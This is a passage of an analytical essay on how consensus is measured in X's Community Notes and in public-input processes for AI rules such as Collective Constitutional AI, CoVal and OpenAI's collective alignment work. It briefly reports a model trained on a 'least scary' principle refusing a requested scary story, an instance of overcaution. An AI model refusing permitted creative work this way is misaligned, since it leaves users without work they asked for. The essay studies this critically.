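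A helpful rating can even lower a note's score. If the model predicts that a rater on the note's side will give it 0.7, a rating of 1 is only 0.3 above the prediction. When a note's average is just above 0.40, this rating lowers it and can push the note back below the threshold.

### Three differences from Polis

Wojcik and colleagues contrast their continuous axis with the opinion groups in Polis. The axis places moderate raters near the middle instead of assigning them to a camp. This avoids the problem of k-means splitting an evenly spread crowd in two, but the axis still depends on which notes people have rated.

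The threshold also means roughly the same thing from month to month, whereas a statement's place in a Polis ranking depends on what else people wrote. But neither method gives each side a veto. In the example, the note with uneven support cleared the original threshold even though seven of the 20 raters on side B found it unhelpful.

The third difference is the question participants answer. Suppose someone posts that the council's chatbot sends every conversation to the police, and a note links to the council's privacy rules, which forbid this. A resident who wants the council to scrap the chatbot might still rate the note helpful. Their rating shows that they think other readers should see the note, but it doesn't show what they think of the chatbot, as a Polis vote on "The city should have a chatbot" would.

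### Which notes the public never sees

The latest figures for the share of notes that X publishes are close to one another. Laprevotte gives 9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, find 10.85% among 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings in X's data from June 2026. They also used keywords to sort some of the notes by topic:

| Topic | Notes | Share published |
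|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11,640 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

Contributors write over one and a half times as many notes about elections as about scams, but X publishes more than twice as many about scams as about elections. Someone who saw only the published notes would therefore think contributors spend much of their time agreeing about fraud. The keywords used to sort notes by topic were mostly English and covered only 21% of the notes, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

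Some of the other notes fall short because they receive too few ratings, rather than because raters disagree about them. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main model and found 529,847 notes that met every condition for display except the intercept threshold. About a third of these had ratings favourable enough that more of the same kind would have brought them over the threshold. Among the older notes in this third, 69% received no more ratings from eligible raters after the third day.

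Laprevotte also tested a different rule that publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. This rule added 35,945 notes, and a separate sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule would publish. X's publication threshold therefore hides some agreement as well as a lot of disagreement.

Notes in small languages also lack ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos find that X publishes 7.8% of Greek notes, but the median Greek note has 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. Once they adjust for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rises to 11.7%, slightly above the overall rate.

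### A divide that the axis doesn't show

All of X's models place people on a single axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as left versus right. But people can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with party. Suppose half the raters on each side trust public health agencies and find a note about vaccines helpful, while the other half don't and find it unhelpful. Under the same assumptions as before, the note's position is 0 and its intercept is 0.10. These numbers make it look like a note that few raters liked and that didn't divide them.

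To see whether such a divide exists, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note a position on a second axis. They tested how many axes were useful by predicting held-back ratings in a later, smaller data release. A second axis reduced the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third reduced it only to 0.289. They think the second axis reflects trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it.

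They then estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used those positions to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. The second position improved these predictions more than the first did, which is good evidence that raters disagree in a second way on many subjects. The evidence that this disagreement concerns trust is weaker, because nobody asked the raters about trust, the second position in this test matched the one in the main analysis only loosely, and some of the pattern may reflect region or language.

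Whether X publishes a note is closely related to how much the note divides raters on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos selected the 20% that divided raters least on the political axis. Of these, X had published 71.5% of the notes that also divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the notes that divided them most on it.

The divisive notes had low intercepts whether the model used one axis or two, so adding an axis wouldn't get them published under the current rule. X already withholds most of them, and it is hard to call that a mistake if the aim is broad agreement. But a single-axis model doesn't show why a note scored low, because it can't distinguish a note that half the raters liked and the other half rejected from one that left nearly everyone lukewarm.

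Andreou and Sirivianos leave open what X should do about this. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it across either would be more lenient. Some notes that X now shows have support from left and right but still split raters on the second axis.

### Three in ten displayed notes disappear

Raters can keep voting after X displays a note, and X stops displaying it if its score falls too far. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of these (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. About 7% of all the notes were displayed and kept their helpful status.

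Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or was by someone with many followers, and less likely if the post was about science or the economy.

To find out why notes disappear, Chuai and colleagues compared ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. They used past ratings to identify which raters usually agreed with the note's author and which usually disagreed. The number of ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters who usually agreed with the author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more negative. Both changes were larger for the notes that disappeared.

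The opponents cast only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. When Chuai and colleagues removed those ratings and reran the scoring model, scores rose the most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised or strategic rating, more than note quality, causes notes to disappear.

That goes further than the evidence. Removing the people most likely to dislike a note will usually raise its score, whatever their motives. Luck probably plays a part too. X displays a note once its score crosses the threshold, so some notes will appear because their first raters happened to like them, and their scores will fall as more ratings come in. In those cases, the early display overstated the agreement and the later ratings corrected it. A Polis statement that ranks high on ten votes has the same problem.

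### Did opinions converge in 2022?

The scoring rule may also change how people rate. Until 28 February 2022, a note needed helpful ratings from at least 84% of its raters, whoever they were. The bridging rule then replaced this requirement. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the change with the seven months after it.

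They fitted the same model to both periods and found that raters split less neatly into two camps in the later one. They also built a network of who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably, then divided it into the two camps that came closest to having only favourable links within each camp and only unfavourable links between them. An alignment score of 1 means that every link fits this pattern, and 0 means that the network fits it no better than chance. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of unfavourable links rose from 32% to 39%.

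Unfavourable links became more common, and the notes' intercepts didn't change detectably. If people had come to share one another's opinions, they should have liked one another's notes more. Bertani and colleagues found that the two camps also became less distinct among people who rated notes in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain the change. These raters also became slightly less lenient.

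More plausibly, raters adapted to the rule. They saw a banner stating that "Note statuses aren't reached by majority rule" and that a note needed agreement from people who had disagreed in the past. Rating an ally's weak note as helpful could help get it displayed under the old rule, but would achieve little under the new one without support from the other side. A contributor might respond by rating allies more critically or writing in a more neutral tone, without changing any of their political views.

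The news may also have contributed. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the rule changed, and Andreou and Sirivianos find that notes about the war divide people along both of their axes. Many such notes arriving at once could make the old camps less distinct even if everyone rated as before. Bertani and colleagues don't compare topics, and they acknowledge that their study can't establish cause.

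They suggest that people may rate more notes as unhelpful because it is an easy way to earn Rating Impact, a score that new contributors need before they can write notes. But X introduced that score only in September 2022, the last month of the study, so it can't explain much of the increase.

### When raters are marked on agreement

Rating Impact gives raters a more direct reason to adapt, because the score rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to see how this affected raters on the less populated side of the axis.

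The share of raters on that side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their position matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters in the minority also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, a drop of 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

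Alimohammadi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each rating is a weighted average of what the rater thinks and what they expect the outcome to be. Someone who would honestly give a note 0 but expects it to succeed might lean towards 0.3 if the expected outcome has a weight of 30%. The model assumes that raters give the expected outcome more weight when a note is controversial.

A few conformists could change a result. With the current penalty, the note with uneven support scored 0.35. If three of the seven raters on side B who found it unhelpful had instead gone along with the majority, it would have scored 0.41 and passed the threshold. The note would then seem to have more agreement than it did. But if people in the minority avoid controversial notes altogether, those notes will be less likely to get support from both sides, and fewer will appear.

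The data fit this account but don't prove it. Community Notes was also expanding in late 2022, and positions on the axis are relative, so adding new raters can shift the positions of existing ones. Alimohammadi and colleagues did find that existing raters shifted more than newcomers. But the model's error on each week's ratings more than doubled after the change, so the correlation may have weakened partly because the model described all raters less accurately.

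X had rewarded agreement even earlier, though less visibly. In the original method, the software ignored raters whose ratings matched the provisional status of notes less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. The software therefore measured agreement among people who tended to agree with its results, although the filter didn't simply favour one party, because a note's status required support across the axis.

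### What a visible note says about agreement, and what a missing one doesn't

A visible note is reasonable evidence that the raters whose ratings counted found it helpful across the main divide, at least when X displayed it, but not that most people on each side would. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to samples of Twitter users who weren't contributors. Nearly 80% of Democrats thought the notes selected by the bridging model were helpful, but only close to half of Republicans did. Some of the notes in their final survey had scored below the threshold for public display, so the gap might be smaller for notes that the public sees.

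The bridging rule still did better than the old one. Democrats rated its notes about 3 points more helpful than notes from the comparison methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. The raters are also an unusual group, since Andreou and Sirivianos find that the most active tenth cast 61.5% of all ratings.

Readers can infer much less from the absence of a note. Often nobody has written one. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,685 English-language posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Only 53.6% had received any proposed note, and political posts were less likely than others to have one. Where a note has been proposed, it may be missing because it split the raters, received too few ratings, or was shown and later removed. A reader can't tell from the post which of these happened, and only a split among raters is evidence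 of disagreement.

Researchers can do better, because X also releases the ratings of notes it doesn't display. But this is becoming harder. Andreou and Sirivianos report that the release from early July 2026 contained only about a quarter as many usable ratings as the one from three weeks earlier, and X keeps only the latest release online.

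## When the consensus list becomes rules for an AI model

If no note appears under a post on X, the post stays as it was. A missing rule matters more when a company trains a chatbot on a consensus list, because the chatbot still has to respond somehow to questions the list doesn't cover.

The best-documented case is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how they used Polis to collect rules from the American public and trained a language model on them. They built on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method that starts from a list of written principles, or constitution. An AI system compares two possible responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training on many of these choices makes the model more likely to give responses that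 fit the principles.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. The sample therefore represents adults already following the subject.

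The team wrote 21 seed statements, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements, about a quarter. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot had no way to report anything. An AI agent with access to email can, so people may now have a real disagreement about whether it should.

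Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. The total is 92 more than the number of participants reported in the paper, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

To decide how many statements to keep, Huang and colleagues counted the ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was already using for its Claude models. There were 95, so they added statements, starting with the highest group-informed consensus scores, until they also had 95 ideas. The resulting cut-off was 0.723. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length so that the training would work equally well with both. The length of Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how high a statement had to score, and a longer one would have let lower-scoring statements into the public's constitution.

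Three people then merged similar statements. Judging by the published list of merges, roughly 110 statements became 75 principles. For example, separate statements about the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities became one principle. Participants had voted on the original statements but not on the combined principle.

Finally, the team reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turned a minimum standard into something to maximise. Someone who agrees that a chatbot shouldn't be scary may still want it to write a horror story when asked. The public constitution includes an instruction to choose the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused when the team asked for a very scary story about death. A second model, trained on Anthropic's constitution,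 wrote the story.

The two models differed only in their constitutions. They scored about the same on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. None of these tests measured whether it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any specific principle.

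### How much agreement was there?

Huang and colleagues report "relatively low polarization and high consensus" and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* also reports "a high degree of consensus on most statements".

The scores support much of this. The median score of all 275 statements was 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% agreement in each of the two groups. So agreement was high across the whole pool, not only among the statements the team selected. Chance can't explain much of this agreement, since statements received well over a hundred votes on average.

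The statements that became principles were even more popular. To reach 0.723, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both groups, or at least 72% in one group if everyone in the other agreed. A bare majority would have fallen far short, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority".

The claim of low polarization is based on a weaker measure. For each statement, the team took the difference between the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed, and subtracted it from 1. A statement with 85% agreement, 10% disagreement and 5% passes scores 0.25, which was also the median. Like the variance of the votes, this index doesn't take opinion groups into account. If all 708 members of one group agreed with a statement and all 386 members of the other disagreed, the statement would score 0.71 rather than the maximum of 1.

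No evidence supports the suggestion about partisan divides. The team didn't recruit people by party, and it chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. Democrats and Republicans may have agreed on most of the statements, but the published analysis can't show whether they did.

The pool also limits what the scores mean, because it consisted mostly of participants' own statements, which tend to be easy to agree with. High agreement on those doesn't establish that people agree about the hardest choices in designing a chatbot. Policymakers would not have learned this from Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a short memo on the experiment that mentions neither the two opinion groups nor the statements that missed the cut-off.

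### Both halves of a trade-off, and no way to choose

The seeds give a better idea of where people disagreed. Before voting began, the team marked eight of its 21 seeds as potentially controversial. Comparing the list of seeds with the final constitution gives this result:

| Statements | Number | Included in the public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds marked as potentially controversial | 8 | 0 |
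| Other seeds | 13 | 9 |
| Whole pool | 275 | About 110 |

The eight statements include ones about free speech, historical injustices, marginalised communities, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. Another is about conspiracy theories, which one principle also mentions, but that principle seems to come from a different statement. If each of the eight had the same 40% chance of inclusion as the rest of the pool, the chance of all eight being left out would be less than 2%.

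Overall, seed statements did about as well as participants' statements. How well a statement did apparently depended on whether its writer was looking for a dispute, not on whether they were an organiser or a participant.

Two of the eight seed statements oppose each other. One is that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other is that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues wrote both statements themselves, but list them among the "conflicting public statements" that failed because the opinion groups disagreed.

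The final constitution still supports both values. One principle favours the response that most encourages "the common good between humans", and another the response that "most respects human autonomy". No principle covers what to do when these conflict. Participants could accept each value on its own, but the statements that made them choose between the two fell below the cut-off. The team acknowledges that it left trade-offs between principles to the model.

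A statement could be left out even if people weren't divided over it. The cut-off was higher than the median score, so more than half of the statements in the pool fell below it, including some that about 84% of both groups accepted. Others, perhaps including "AI should have emotion", may have fallen below it because both groups rejected them, and the team didn't turn those rejections into rules.

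Some of the overlap between the two constitutions also came from the organisers. Anthropic estimates that about half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in its own, and gives a principle on human rights, equality and discrimination as an example. But that principle began as one of the seven seed statements that the team based on Anthropic's constitution, so participants endorsed it but didn't come up with it independently.

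### Who decides when there is no rule

The two constitutions cover different subjects:

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Don't give it, but general questions about medicine are fine | No specific rule |
| Non-Western audiences | Several rules against offending them | No specific rule |
| Children | Prefer responses that would be suitable to share with them | No specific rule |
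| Frightening content | No specific rule | Prefer the least scary response |
| People with disabilities | No specific rule | Be understanding, accessible and adaptable |

Participants could vote on a seed statement that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, such as medical or legal advice, but this is not among the 75 principles. A model trained on those principles still has to respond when a user asks how much ibuprofen to take. The principle of being "as helpful to the user as possible" might favour giving a dose, while the principle of being "least likely to cause harm" might favour refusing.

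The model's earlier training then has a large influence. Huang and colleagues gave both models the same pretraining data, the same human feedback about helpfulness and the same prompts. This made the experiment fair, but it also means Anthropic's choices affected the public model wherever the public's principles didn't settle the matter.

The same would happen to the city council if it trained its chatbot on every statement that scored at least 0.723. Two of the residents' statements, that the chatbot should make clear it is not a person and that it should admit what it doesn't know, would score about 0.84 and become rules. "The chatbot should decline medical questions" would score only 0.18 and "The chatbot should answer any lawful question an adult asks" only 0.21, so neither would become a rule. The chatbot would then treat medical questions however the supplier's model already did, which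 would give the cautious group its way if the model declined them and the permissive group its way if it answered them. In both cases the supplier would have made the decision, probably before the council asked residents.

People who disagree about a subject can sometimes agree on how a chatbot should handle it. Several principles in the public constitution ask for balance and impartiality, and the public model declined to give political opinions more often than the other model. As a result, its answers to opinion-survey questions resembled those of every political group slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Neutrality may well be what both sides want when a user asks the chatbot's opinion on abortion. But it doesn't help with the ibuprofen question, because the chatbot must either give a dose or withhold it.

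### Other ways to turn agreement into rules

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, which had GPT-4 draft policy clauses from responses with high agreement in every group, added a step that Collective Constitutional AI lacked. After experts and members of the public had suggested changes, about 1,000 more Americans voted on the finished policy as a whole. This is direct evidence of package acceptance:

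| Policy for AI assistants | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |

In the votes on individual clauses of the medical policy, 81% supported having the AI make clear that it is not a doctor. Only 63%, the lowest figure for any clause, supported the rule that it should offer scientific information but no diagnosis or treatment advice. These votes let readers see that the clause settling the harder question has less support, but still a majority.

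The timing of the question may affect these figures. When the organisers asked people about a policy before and after they voted on its clauses, support was higher the second time in every case. The paper also states that its method "does not directly handle" issues that require a decision but lack consensus. For these, it suggests that organisers could count approvals instead of requiring agreement across groups.

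*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) drafts a constitution without asking participants to vote on principles. Half of it comes from people's written descriptions of the values an AI should follow. A language model splits these descriptions into single principles. Software then converts each principle into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences end up close together, and groups nearby principles into clusters. A language model summarises the most central principles in each cluster. The method then ranks the clusters by how tightly packed their principles are, using this as a "proxy for consensus".

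The tightness of a cluster is a poor proxy for public agreement, because it shows only that people wrote similar sentences. Suppose three people write almost the same thing, each at a distance of 0.1 from the centre of their cluster, while 300 people express another idea in more varied words, each at a distance of 0.3 from the centre of theirs. The average squared distance is 0.01 for the first cluster and 0.09 for the second, so the three people's principle ranks higher. The method also doesn't measure whether everyone else objects to that principle.

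Bell and colleagues warn that their scores "should not be interpreted as valid expressions of support from stakeholders", and they want the people affected to discuss and ratify any constitution before a developer uses it. Their surveys show why a separate vote on the whole document matters. In one, 40 of 51 people preferred the new constitution for governing AI in the United States to one that software had inferred only from people's choices between responses. But when 50 other people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, the two sets did not differ significantly in how suitable people found them for that purpose.

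### When organisers choose the questions

Developers can also choose what people judge, and deliberately pick cases that might divide them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses to prompts for which the ideal response might be subjective. They ranked four responses to each prompt, three of which OpenAI had generated to reflect different opinions about the best answer. OpenAI then compared these rankings with those of an AI model told to apply OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave.

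On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with the model, not agreement among the participants. Two people who each agree with the model on 80% of choices between two responses agree with each other on only 60% if they differ from the model on different choices. The model's earlier training on human preferences may also have brought its rankings closer to people's.

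OpenAI chose contested prompts, but its proposed changes to the Model Spec focused on preferences that participants shared. It left their disagreements to future research and acknowledged that in some cases "no single default will satisfy everyone".

OpenAI researchers later released data that preserve more of the disagreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of criteria for judging responses to 986 of the prompts. The full set has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict, and participants rated them from −10 to 10. For each prompt, the core set keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core set omits two criteria that are in the full set, one for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and the other for including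 relevant Islamic context.

A list that leaves out conflicting criteria can still include rules on disputed questions. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would see the second criterion as taking a side. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

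A follow-up study with 982 people also shows how combining preferences can hide differences between individuals. When two responses were compared, the crowd as a whole ranked the one that better met the core criteria higher in 76% of cases. Individual participants preferred that response only a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the gap may be noise, because many of the responses were rewrites of the same text and people may not have had strong preferences between them.

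The largest of these studies, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found wide variation even on everyday requests. For each prompt, the researchers prepared responses at opposite ends of a value divide, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning. A grieving person, for example, might want comfort that draws on their faith or purely secular advice. The researchers also included a balanced response and one that a language model had written without special instructions.

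In every country, most people's average choices were near the middle, but many leaned clearly towards one end or the other. The 21 language models the researchers tested were much more alike. Their English responses almost always favoured secular values and individual self-expression, and their range matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Some of the variation between people is due to chance. Each person probably saw only about seven prompts for each of the two main divides. If everyone picked at random from the religious, balanced and secular responses, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, about a quarter would still average below 0.3 or above 0.7. The researchers' choice of responses also encouraged variation, just as opposing pairs of seed statements encourage disagreement on Polis.

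But the alternative has a serious fault. When Zhang and colleagues had a model generate four responses in the usual way, the set usually contained no traditional response. People can't express a preference for an answer they aren't offered, so data collected this way will make them seem more alike than they are.

These studies measure agreement in different ways, so they can't show exactly how much it falls when organisers choose the items. The seeds in Collective Constitutional AI offer the closest thing to a direct comparison, because the same people voted on all the statements. They accepted most of the organisers' uncontroversial seeds, but none of the controversial ones reached the cut-off.

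### The case for using only shared principles

Several arguments support leaving contested matters out of a constitution. One model may serve people who disagree deeply, and a rule that half of them reject would impose the other half's values on them. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than try to find the true moral theory. *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, a report on another attempt to base a model on shared values, adds that a single model that both Republicans and Democrats consider wise might keep competing models without morality from proliferating.

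A small survey is also a weak mandate for settling a moral dispute. OpenAI points out that its participants judged prompts one at a time and may not have considered wider risks such as large-scale political persuasion. It therefore wants more deliberation and expert advice before making more consequential changes.

Shared principles can still affect how a model behaves. About half of the concepts in the public constitution, including an emphasis on people with disabilities, were not in Anthropic's, and the model trained on the public constitution was less biased. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) values the process more than the resulting model, and argues that written principles make it easier for the public to understand and influence how AI behaves.

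These are good reasons not to turn a narrow majority's view into a universal rule, but much weaker reasons to let the developer decide instead. If the council's residents are divided over medical questions and the rules leave the subject out, the chatbot will still follow some policy, so the omission doesn't protect either group from having the other's preference imposed on it. The developer's policy may be the best one available, particularly where safety requires expert knowledge, but the public's agreement on other subjects doesn't make that policy more legitimate.

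Public input could also make the most difference in contested cases. A developer would probably make its chatbot honest and polite without a survey. It is much less likely to guess what people want when they disagree, or to know how strongly the losing side would object. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That description is fair when public disagreement can change a model's default behaviour, but less so when the developer adopts what people agree on and settles the rest through internal review.

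## How to correct for apparent consensus

After collecting the votes, a convener can still correct for chance, uneven routing and a choice of groups that makes agreement look higher than it is. But the convener has to fix gaps in the questions before voting opens, because no calculation can supply votes on a trade-off that participants never saw.

### What participants see

The simplest way to avoid missing votes is to show everyone the same short list of statements. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 33 votes on a first visit where most people could get through everything available, and 27 in the same time where new statements kept coming. A list of about 30 statements therefore looks realistic, though the conveners who kept their pools small may have differed in other ways too. If everyone votes on everything, the council can also count how many people accept any combination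 of rules, which it can't do when most votes are missing.

The drawback is that residents can't add statements, so whoever picks the 30 has much more influence. The council could collect statements one week and hold the vote the next. But few participants come back for a second session, so most of the voters would have to be new recruits.

If the pool is too large for a fixed list, the council can show statements at random. With 400 residents casting 30 votes each on 200 statements, every statement gets about 60 votes, and an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points. But many of those votes go to statements that hardly anyone likes, and purely random routing is a poor way to find a representative list, for the reasons Halpern and colleagues give. They suggest that a conversation could use two routing rules, each for some of the statements a participant sees. The council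 might draw each resident's first ten statements at random, use an adaptive rule for the rest, and calculate agreement only from the first ten. With 400 residents, that leaves 20 random votes per statement and a margin of about 18 points, so this works better in large exercises.

Neither method helps if the pool avoids difficult subjects. In Anthropic's experiment, the seeds the team had marked as controversial did most to reveal where people disagreed. The council can find its own disputes in meeting minutes, complaints and the demands of groups that oppose the chatbot. It could also follow the example of the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, where representatives of each side reviewed the wording of every question before participants saw it. This takes time. A pool full of disputes will also make residents look more divided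 than they are, so the council should report the results for the controversial seeds separately.

The council can measure residents' tendency to agree with any statement by showing the opposite wording to a random half of them. Suppose 60% of one half agree that the chatbot should decline medical questions, while 48% of the other half disagree that it should answer them. Both figures measure support for declining, so their average, 54%, is a better estimate than either. The 12-point gap is about what Cruz and colleagues found on their cheaper survey panel. Splitting residents this way loses little precision, because everyone's vote still counts towards the average. Writing a fair opposite is harder. The opposite of "The chatbot should be polite" is something like "It doesn't matter whether the chatbot is polite", rather than "The chatbot should be rude".

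If 85% of residents want to keep the telephone helpline and 85% want libraries to stay open later, but the city can afford only one, the council has to ask residents which they would choose. In the peacebuilders' rankings, statements with nearly the same agreement had very different priority scores, which is good evidence that asking people to choose adds information. But 20 statements make 190 possible pairs, so the council should save these questions for trade-offs it faces. It should also let people answer "neither", because some will think the choice is a false one.

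### Checking the agreement rates

To correct for luck, the council can divide participants into two random halves. It picks the top statements using one half's votes and reports how many people in the other half agreed with each one. A statement that ranked high because it happened to reach friendly voters will usually get less agreement from the second half.

The council has to divide people rather than votes, because one person's votes on similar statements tend to be correlated. It should also form the opinion groups from the first half, then place each person from the second half using their votes on statements other than the one being checked. Otherwise, a vote could help determine the voter's group and then count again as evidence of what that group thinks. Choosing from half the votes makes the list slightly worse. The check matters most when each group has cast about ten votes on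 a statement, and much less at forty.

Uneven routing calls for weights. In the earlier example, 100 residents from a parents' newsletter cast 40 votes on a statement, 32 of them agrees, while 100 from a technology forum cast ten, with four agrees. The raw result was 72% instead of the true 60%. A newsletter resident had a 40% chance of voting on the statement, so each of their votes should count for 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 people. Each forum resident's vote should count for 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 people:

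(32 × 2.5 + 4 × 10) ÷ 200 = 60%

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less certain, because ten people now account for half of the result. The 50 weighted votes carry about as much information as 32 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't correct for residents who had no chance of seeing the statement. The council needs to know each resident's chance of seeing it, which Polis's exports don't include. Gelauff reconstructed the intended chances from the routing formula and the order of votes, but recommends that platforms record what each participant saw and how likely they were to see it at the time.

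The opinion groups are easier to check, because the council can recompute them repeatedly from the final votes. It might look for two, three, four and five groups, add a split based on the medical question, and report each statement's lowest agreement rate under each grouping. It could also use the scores by Blair and colleagues that average over many splits. Gelauff's early simulations suggest that the groups can also change quite a bit if the software accounts for which statements are reworded versions of earlier ones, so it is worth merging near-duplicates first.

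Regrouping voters too many times and looking for the lowest figure among small groups exaggerates disagreement, just as picking the highest-scoring of many statements exaggerates agreement. Suppose 85% of people in each of five groups accept a statement, and 20 people in each group vote on it. The chance that at least one group will show agreement of 70% or less is about 29%. The council should decide which groupings to use before it sees the results, and ignore small dips in small groups.

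### What to publish beside the list

When voting closes, the council already has most of the information needed to prevent a misleading headline. It can publish the number of statements it considered, a chart of all their agreement rates, the statements that divided the groups most and the ones that every group rejected. Publishing these would cost the council almost nothing, and readers could have used them to tell apart the two cities with the same top ten. Revel and Pénigaud propose similar summaries that would set out "irreconcilable tensions" beside areas of consensus and give people's reasons for their opinions.

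Results for small minorities are harder to publish responsibly. If 12 of 20 screen-reader users accept a rule, support among all the city's screen-reader users could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The council can publish both numbers so that readers know how little evidence there is, but a better option is to recruit extra people from groups that a rule particularly affects. In very small groups, even a count may reveal how somebody voted.

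A council that uses a language model to write the summary should check it against these figures. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that such summaries can underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model receives people's opinions. The study collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and had people judge the summaries, because language models' judgments agreed only weakly with those of humans.

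### Popular statements that also matter

Even when agreement rates are accurate, ranking statements by consensus can produce a list of things the council was going to do anyway. To account for importance, the council could have officials rate each statement's stakes from 0 to 1, then multiply that rating by the consensus score. A harmless statement with a consensus score of 0.81 and stakes of 0.2 would get 0.16, while a more important one with a consensus score of 0.49 and stakes of 0.8 would get 0.39.

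Nobody can read 0.39 as a level of agreement, and a high rating for stakes could hide weak support. Using the rating as a filter would be clearer. Officials who haven't seen the votes could mark the statements they already plan to act on, and the council could rank the rest by agreement alone. Officials could abuse this by marking unwelcome ideas as already planned, so the council should publish the statements they removed. The council could also use DELTA to find ambiguous rules, though that measure doesn't detect trivial ones.

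A blunter option is to filter statements by approval alone, which requires no judgment about their content. In their tests on Polis data, Halpern and colleagues removed every statement with more than 60% approval, and they suggest that conveners might do the same to see beyond uncontroversial issues. This is useful for finding disputes, but it would also discard important proposals that were popular.

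None of these filters can show that people accept the selected rules together. The direct remedy is to have people vote on the whole package, as they did on the AI policies in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. The peacebuilders' final vote on individual statements is a good model for running it. Everyone voted on every statement, and the organisers used no AI to fill in missing votes, because errors in earlier steps could have undermined the claim of common ground.

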